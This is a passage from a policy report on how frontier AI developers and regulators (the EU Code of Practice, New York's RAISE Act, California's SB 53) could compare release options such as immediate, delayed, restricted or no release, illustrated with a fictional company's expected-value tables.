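The Code of Practice lets a signatory compare a new model with a "safe reference model". If the new model is similarly safe or safer for a particular risk, the signatory can do less, such as skipping outside evaluation for that risk. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out or have gone through the full assessment, and the signatory needs to know it well. This favours the signatory's own earlier models, though a rival's model could qualify if the signatory had enough information about it, which would be easier with open weights.

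The conditions limit how much small differences between successive models can add up. The new model can't score more than negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant tests, and a model that has only passed this comparison can't become the reference for the next one. But a model that predates the safety chapter can serve as a reference without a full assessment, unless there is reason to think its risks are unacceptable, and the comparison is then only as reliable as the evidence about that older model.

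The Code's security exemption depends on what rivals have released. A signatory does not have to meet the Code's security requirements for a model if that model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This is sensible, because a thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than one available for free. The downloadable model must already exist, so a developer can't claim the exemption by predicting next year's releases.

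But this baseline has no upper limit. Each time someone publishes stronger weights, signatories may stop protecting more capable models. The theft of any one of these models might add little to what the public can already download, even though the overall danger has grown. The Code's separate test of acceptable risk still applies to them, but under the exemption alone, one careless rival can lower the security standard for every signatory with slightly less capable models.

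### OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, uses two baselines. The one for biological weapons is fixed at the tools available in 2021. It excludes rivals' later models, so ten small improvements appear as one large one.

Under a separate clause, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

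The last condition would prevent two companies from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. A third company with very weak safeguards could still lead both to lower theirs. OpenAI could also judge each of several reductions too small to be meaningful without considering their combined effect, unless it always measured from the same starting point.

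Anthropic previously promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, drops that promise for times when Anthropic has no significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

In the formula, a significant lead means a long lag, so a pause would prevent more harm. But this benefit falls gradually as the lead shrinks, and can still be large when a rival is only two months behind. The developer could also restrict its model instead of pausing, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

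Anthropic's regular risk reports could reveal a build-up of risk across its own models, but they would not solve the problem that arises when several companies reason in the same way. If two developers are equally advanced, neither has a significant lead, so each could point to the other to justify continuing, however great the danger. An agreement to wait would change the baseline for both, because each would have less reason to expect the other to release.

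## What a comparison of release options would require

A developer could compare its release options in six steps. It would already have much of the material, because the EU's Code of Practice and the state laws require risk estimates, lists of intended uses and reasons for proceeding. The main new work would be repeating the risk estimates for each option and working out what people would lose if the model were released later or to fewer people.

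### Earlier proposals based on environmental review

In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed "algorithmic impact assessments". *The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage* (2022) says that environmental impact statements inspired the idea, because they let the public and outside experts take part in complex technical decisions.

*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) proposed a "Human Impact Statement" for decisions made with algorithms. Katyal drew partly on California's environmental law and wanted the duty to be substantive, not just procedural. The people responsible would have to explore "reasonable, less discriminatory, alternatives". For example, if a hiring algorithm rejected too many older applicants, the company might train it on different data or have it predict skill instead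 of length of service.

Organisations completing UNESCO's 2023 assessment must say whether they considered doing the job without an algorithm. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) recommends answering that question again at the end of the assessment, when the organisation knows more about the likely harms. A town might then find that caseworkers could allocate housing as well as an algorithm could, with less risk.

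The alternatives in these proposals are a different design or no AI at all, but a frontier developer has usually built its model already and is deciding who gets access to it and when. De Mooy's five outcomes for federal reviewers fit that decision better, though she would not require reviewers to compare them.

Two other papers consider what AI regulators can learn from environmental review. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) credits NEPA with making agencies' decisions more open by requiring agencies to respond to every comment, but warns that algorithmic harms are less tangible than those of a construction project. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) argues that who has to answer to whom matters more than what a report must contain. On that view, a developer could fill in a long form about release options and change nothing if nobody could challenge its answers.

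### The six steps

The middle column of this table combines duties from the Code and the two state laws, so not every developer does all of it.

| Step | What developers already produce | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the purpose | A list of intended uses | A purpose that leaves the date and the audience open |
| 2. List the options | A description of the versions they plan to release | A later release, a narrower one and no release |
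| 3. Estimate harms and benefits | Risk estimates for the planned release | Risk estimates for every option, and benefit estimates |
| 4. State the no-release baseline | Information about other models on the market | Forecasts of what rivals would release, and when |
| 5. Record the choice | Reasons why the risks are acceptable | Reasons for rejecting the other options, written before the developer promises a launch |
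| 6. Update the decision | Revised risk reports | A list, made in advance, of evidence that would widen or stop the release |

### Stating the purpose

Suppose a fictional company, Alder, has trained a model that writes and repairs software. If its managers included a launch date in the statement of purpose, they would rule out other options, as the aviation agency did in the Toledo case. They could instead write "help programmers write and repair software, and earn enough to pay for the next model", which allows for a later or narrower release and discloses the need for revenue. A purpose such as "benefit society" would be too broad, because a critic could demand that Alder study the alternative of giving its budget to hospitals.

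The statement of purpose and need can be short. The 2023 text of NEPA, reproduced in a training presentation by the US association of environmental professionals (NAEP, 2026), requires a statement that "briefly summarizes the underlying purpose and need". For AI, a regulator could prevent the most obvious abuse by forbidding developers to include a release date or a particular group of users in the purpose.

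### Listing the options

Alder has four options:

- **Release now:** everyone gets the model in March.
- **Delay:** Alder tests the model for two more months and releases it in May if the tests find nothing serious.
- **Restrict first:** selected customers get the model in March while Alder runs the same tests, and everyone else gets it in May if the tests go well.
- **Never release:** Alder keeps the model from all customers and says whether its own staff may go on using it.

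A developer that has already decided to release in March could compare that plan only with token options, such as a two-year delay or a release to ten people. To prevent this, a rule could require a strong version of each option. The delay would last no longer than the planned tests, and the restricted group would be as large as the developer could properly vet.

The rule could also let someone outside the product team add an option. The Code already describes a suitable person. Under the allocation of responsibilities that Samwald and colleagues treat as sufficient, at least one executive monitors risk without also running research or products. If that executive believed a six-week delay would be enough to fix a weakness, the company would have to include it in the comparison.

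Outsiders are harder to involve. A federal agency must ask the public for alternatives when it announces an impact statement, but if Alder did the same, it would reveal an unreleased model to its rivals. A public body could instead suggest options in confidence. The Paypers reports that in November 2026 New York launched a research centre at Binghamton University that will help DIGIT, the state's new AI office, review companies' safety frameworks. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it could not yet suggest options for an unreleased model.

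### Estimating harms for each level of access

A signatory of the Code already estimates its model's systemic risks and explains its assumptions about how people will use the model. To compare release options, it would have to do this for each level of access, because the users and safeguards differ.

A version with weaker safeguards can do less harm if fewer people can reach it. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra complied with 8.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests. If criminals made 1,000 such requests to an openly released model that complied at the same rate, they would succeed 85 times. A version for approved security teams might comply with half of all such requests, but if criminals could make only 20, through stolen accounts, they would succeed 10 times.

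The estimate therefore depends on how well the developer checks its users. Testers would have to attack the approval process as well as the model, for example by applying under a false identity or trying to take over an approved account.

### Estimating forgone benefits

Neither the Code nor the state laws require developers to estimate benefits. Developers can start from their sales forecasts and their records of how customers use earlier models. They should count only the benefits that the new model adds beyond those of the tools people already have.

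Alder expects its new model to save 100,000 programmers two more hours each a month than its current model does. At $50 an hour, that is worth $10 million a month. Alder plans to replace the new model next January, after ten months, so releasing it now is worth $100 million. In units of $10 million, the release is worth 10 and a two-month delay costs 2. The selected customers account for half of the benefit, so restricting access to them for two months costs 1. If Alder then withholds the model, those customers will still have gained 1.

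These figures measure benefits to everyone, not Alder's profit. Alder should report its profit separately, so readers can see whether an option looks best only because it earns the company more.

### The four options compared

Alder believes there is a 5 percent chance that the model has a hidden flaw that makes it write code attackers can exploit. In general use, the flaw would cost 100 units, or $1 billion. If the flaw exists, two months of tests would have an 80 percent chance of finding it, and Alder would then withhold the model. The flaw would also cause the selected customers 10 units of harm during the restricted phase, which are included in the 100 if the tests miss it.

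There is thus a 4 percent chance of a flaw that the tests would find and a 1 percent chance of one they would miss. The last column gives the sum of the results, each multiplied by its probability.

| Option | No flaw (95%) | Flaw the tests would find (4%) | Flaw the tests would miss (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | −90 | −90 | 9.5 − 3.6 − 0.9 = 5 |
| Delay | 8 | 0 | −92 | 7.6 + 0 − 0.92 = 6.68 |
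| Restrict first | 9 | −9 | −91 | 8.55 − 0.36 − 0.91 = 7.28 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Restricting first is the best option. Releasing now is much better than never releasing, so a developer that compared only those two options would launch in March and give up 2.28 units ($22.8 million) of expected value.

Different figures can change the ranking. If the tests took four months and were no better at finding the flaw, the loss from delay would be 4, leaving the option worth only 4.76, less than releasing now. Delaying is worse than releasing now whenever that loss exceeds 3.75. Alder would still do better to restrict first, unless the loss from restricting also became much larger.

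Delay would beat restriction if the harm during the restricted phase exceeded 25, for example because the selected customers were banks. Restriction's expected value is currently 0.6 higher than delay's. Each extra unit of harm lowers it by 0.04, because the harm matters only in the 4 percent of cases where the tests find the flaw. An extra 15 units, which would raise the harm from 10 to 25, would therefore make the two options equal.

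### Benefits for defenders

Companies that build models with hacking skills often object that a delay leaves defenders without a useful tool. The comparison can include that loss. Suppose Alder's model would also repair dangerous weaknesses in widely used software, and getting these repairs in March instead of May is worth another 2. That raises the value of releasing now from 5 to 7. The delay gains none of the early repairs, so its value stays at 6.68 and immediate release becomes the better option.

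But if Alder's selected customers include the people who maintain that software, restricting first also gains the extra 2, which brings it to 9.28. Small companies outside the group would still have to wait, so the gain would be smaller if those companies maintained much of the important software. The Code's recitals already encourage safeguards that reduce danger while preserving useful abilities, and a restricted release to defenders can do this.

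### Invented numbers

Nobody can measure a 5 percent chance of a hidden flaw, and critics can fairly say that the table makes guesses look precise. But Alder can choose well without an exact figure. If all the other figures stay the same, the best option depends on the chance of a flaw as follows:

| Chance of a flaw | Best option |
|---|---|
| Below 1.5% | Release now |
| 1.5% to 12.5% | Restrict first |
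| 12.5% to 30% | Delay |
| Above 30% | Never release |

Two managers who put the chance at 2 percent and 12 percent would disagree about the danger but still choose the same plan. If one of them said 1 percent instead, they would choose different plans, and they would know they had to settle their disagreement about the chance.

Changing one figure at a time can make a result look more secure than it is. Restricting first is still worth more than releasing now if Alder lowers the chance of a flaw to 2 percent, or if it instead lowers the tests' success rate from 80 to 50 percent. But if Alder makes both changes, releasing now is worth 8 and restricting first is worth 7.82. A developer that wants to launch could get the answer it wants by adjusting several estimates slightly, so it should have to show what happens when the uncertain estimates change together.

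Developers may also fear that a wrong estimate will bring a penalty. New York prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law the State Senate passed exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. An honest forecast that turned out to be wrong should qualify.

### The value of waiting to learn

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why a delay can be worthwhile. They studied the choice between developing a natural area now and preserving it while people learn more about its value. An old forest that is cut down can't grow back within a lifetime. Arrow and Fisher showed that losing the chance to choose again counts against developing now, even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind taking risks. Economists call the value of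 keeping that chance **option value**.

If Alder waited two months and then released the model whatever the tests found, waiting would be worth 5 − 2 = 3. But Alder can withhold the model if the tests find the flaw, which avoids a loss of 92 in 4 percent of cases. That adds 0.04 × 92 = 3.68, raising the value of waiting to 6.68. Waiting is better than releasing immediately because the 3.68 gained is more than the 2 lost to the delay.

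The value of a delay therefore depends on what the developer learns and is willing to act on. Alder's tests would have to find the flaw at least 43 percent of the time for the delay to be as good as an immediate release. If Alder had already promised the model to customers for May and would not break that promise, the delay would have no option value.

Option value is smaller when a decision is easier to reverse. Suppose Alder keeps the model on its own servers and can withdraw it as soon as someone reports the flaw, so that a missed flaw costs 40, including lost sales, instead of 100. Releasing now is worth 8, restricting first 7.88 and delaying 7.28. If Alder published the weights, it could not withdraw them, and the cost would stay at 100 or rise. The same model might therefore be ready for hosted release in March but not for open release.

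In Arrow and Fisher's setting, people learn simply by waiting. A developer, however, may learn more by letting people use the model, because customers do things that testers didn't think of. If feedback from the selected customers raised the chance of finding the flaw to 90 percent, restricting first would be worth 7.69.

### Stating the no-release baseline

The table sets "never release" at zero, which assumes customers would otherwise keep their current tools, but a rival might offer them something better. If programmers would get half the benefit from a rival's model anyway, the release adds only half as much benefit. The flaw in Alder's model would still do all its harm, because the rival's model doesn't have it. Releasing now falls to 0 and restricting first falls to 2.94, so competition strengthens the case for caution here. For misuse that a rival's model would also allow, Alder would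 have to adjust the harm too, using the substitution formula.

Signatories already gather some of the information this comparison would require. The Code lists market analyses of other models and forecasts of general trends among the methods they can use. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and may base the estimate on forecasts made jointly with other providers. They would still have to predict whether and when rivals would release their own models.

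The AI Office is better placed to make this forecast than any one company. It receives these estimates from every signatory and could combine them into a range, such as "a comparable model is likely within three to six months", without identifying any company. Developers could then all use the same range, so none could pick an unusually early date to make its own release look harmless. Officials would need to keep the range wide enough that competitors could not work out each other's launch plans.

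### Recording the choice before a launch commitment

Alder should finish its comparison before it announces a date, signs contracts that promise access, or books a launch event, because each of these commits it to one plan. The Code requires a signatory to confirm its safety framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market. A comparison finished two weeks before release would probably be too late, because large customers often know about a launch by then.

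The record could be a few pages long. It would list the options, give the estimates and main uncertainties for each, and explain why the company chose one and rejected the others. If Alder released the model in March to beat a rival, it would have to say so.

Part of the record would be dangerous to publish. An estimate of how often criminals could get past a filter, with examples, could help them do it. Existing rules deal with this, because the AI Office receives more information than the public and both states allow redactions.

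*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. States could use the same platform to share full comparisons of release options.

Keeping a comparison confidential prevents outsiders from finding and correcting its mistakes. But much of a comparison is not sensitive. Alder could publish the length of the delay it considered, the share of customers in its restricted group and the value of the programmers' time without helping an attacker. A reader might then point out that many programmers already use a rival's model that saves them nearly as much time.

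### Weeks between models

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-6.1 Terra in between. A comparison of release options would come too late to inform decisions at this pace if it took the two years that federal agencies have to complete an environmental impact statement.

Alder could save time by preparing the comparison while it tests the model, since the comparison uses the test results. It could also write one general comparison for a family of models and add a short note for each new version. Federal agencies do something similar when they write a broad statement for a whole programme and shorter ones for the projects within it. The Code also lets a company cover several models in one Model Report when it can't explain the risk assessment for one without referring to the others.

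Short notes could hide a gradual build-up of risk, so a rule could require a new comparison after a fixed period, even if no single version had changed much. Six months would match the Code, which normally requires signatories to update the reports on their most capable models at least that often.

Some releases are too urgent or too minor for even a short comparison. A company replacing a model that is leaking customers' data should be able to release the replacement first and write the explanation afterwards.

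### Updating the decision

Suppose that Alder restricts access in March and its tests find no flaw by May. Before the tests, there was a 95 percent chance of no flaw and a 1 percent chance of a flaw that the tests would miss, so the chance of a flaw is now 1 ÷ 96, or about 1 percent. With eight months of use left, releasing the model to everyone is worth 6.96. Restricting it for another two months would be worth 6.66, even if new tests were as likely to catch a remaining flaw as the first tests were. Alder should therefore widen access.

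The company should decide in March what evidence would change its decision. It might agree to stop if testers find exploitable code in more than one of every thousand programs, and to widen access if they find none in ten thousand. Without such a rule, managers who want to launch could dismiss a bad result as a fluke.

The Code already requires signatories to describe foreseeable conditions in which a model's risks would no longer be acceptable, and to monitor the model after release. These duties concern evidence that a model has become too dangerous. A comparison would also need evidence that a restriction is too strict, such as signs that it keeps out thousands of harmless users and stops hardly any criminals.

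After the model is replaced, Alder could compare its estimates with what happened. The results from one model can't prove that a 5 percent estimate was wrong. But if Alder predicted that each programmer would save two hours and they saved only twenty minutes, regulators would know to doubt its next benefit estimate.

### Adding the duty to Measure 7.2

The EU's Code is the best place for a full comparison, because Measure 7.2 already requires signatories to explain to the AI Office how they decided to proceed. The European Commission could add a requirement that signatories describe the release options they considered, the effects of each and the reasons for their choice. The Code's lead drafters suggested reviewing the safety chapter about every two years, so the first review would fall around mid-2027.

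The AI Office could do part of this sooner. Samwald and colleagues wrote that signatories should interpret the chapter in line with the office's guidance on the AI Act. The office could explain in new guidance that a description of "how the decision to proceed" was made should include any options the managers rejected. Signatories must also track key risk management decisions and show them to the office on request, so officials could ask to see the discussion behind a particular launch.

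Guidance could probably make a company reveal options it had considered, but not make it consider new ones. The Commission would have to amend the Code to require that. The amendment would not bind companies that have not signed the Code, and some signatories might leave. Companies can also submit the report to the AI Office as late as launch day, so the amendment would need to set an earlier deadline for the comparison.

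### Using New York's rulemaking power

New York's DIGIT could act without new legislation, because section 1429 of the RAISE Act lets it consider extra reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency. The section gives an expressly non-exhaustive list of three examples: information after a safety incident, "sharing plans and protocols", and sending safety frameworks to the office.

DIGIT could argue that a comparison of release options serves both safety and transparency, and that the law already requires large developers to describe how they review risks and safeguards when they decide to deploy a model. But a developer could reply that section 1429 covers reporting information, not producing a new analysis. The section's three examples all concern information or documents that a company would normally have, and courts often read a general phrase in light of the examples that follow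 it. The legislature also removed the original act's ban on unreasonably risky releases and its annual outside audits, so a judge might doubt that legislators meant to let DIGIT add a demanding new duty.

A narrower rule would be safer. DIGIT could require each large developer to report which release options it considered and why it rejected them, and accept "none" as an answer. This would not require any new analysis, but few companies would want to publish "none" for a model that might help someone build a weapon, so many would probably start comparing options.

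If DIGIT let developers file the full version confidentially, it would have to deal with public records requests. The act exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from disclosure, but doesn't mention reports created under section 1429. Developers would have to rely on the state's general exemption for trade secrets, which may not cover every security detail.

No proposed rule under section 1429 was publicly known by early December 2026. The state has so far concentrated on registering developers and setting filing dates. Its guidance makes summaries of internal risk due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review.

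If DIGIT decides that its power is too narrow, it can recommend changes to the act in the annual report it must publish from 1 January 2028. Legislators may hear proposals before then. Wilson (2026), in *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*, reports that Governor Hochul plans to make AI regulation a main subject of her next annual address. The Attorney General's new AI unit will also develop policy proposals, according to Crowell & Moring.

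### Amending SB 53

California would need a new statute because the agency that receives reports under SB 53, unlike DIGIT, can't make rules. Legislators could amend the law to add a comparison of release options to the topics that a large developer's framework must cover, and to require a summary of that comparison in the transparency report. The Attorney General could then seek a penalty if a company left out the summary or failed to follow its own method.

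An amendment would give the state clear authority, and legislators could name the options that every developer must include. They would have to write those details carefully, because no California agency could later correct a weak list or reject a token comparison. Legislators could avoid this problem by also giving an agency rulemaking power, but that would make the bill more controversial.

Even a simple bill would be hard to pass, because developers could raise the same speech and trade-secret objections as before. A bill passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, and Congress might override it before then.

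New York could therefore get a short public report soonest, if DIGIT chose the narrower rule. The EU could get a more detailed comparison, because companies can give the AI Office information they would not publish. California's route is the slowest, but the only one in which elected legislators would decide directly whether developers must compare their options.
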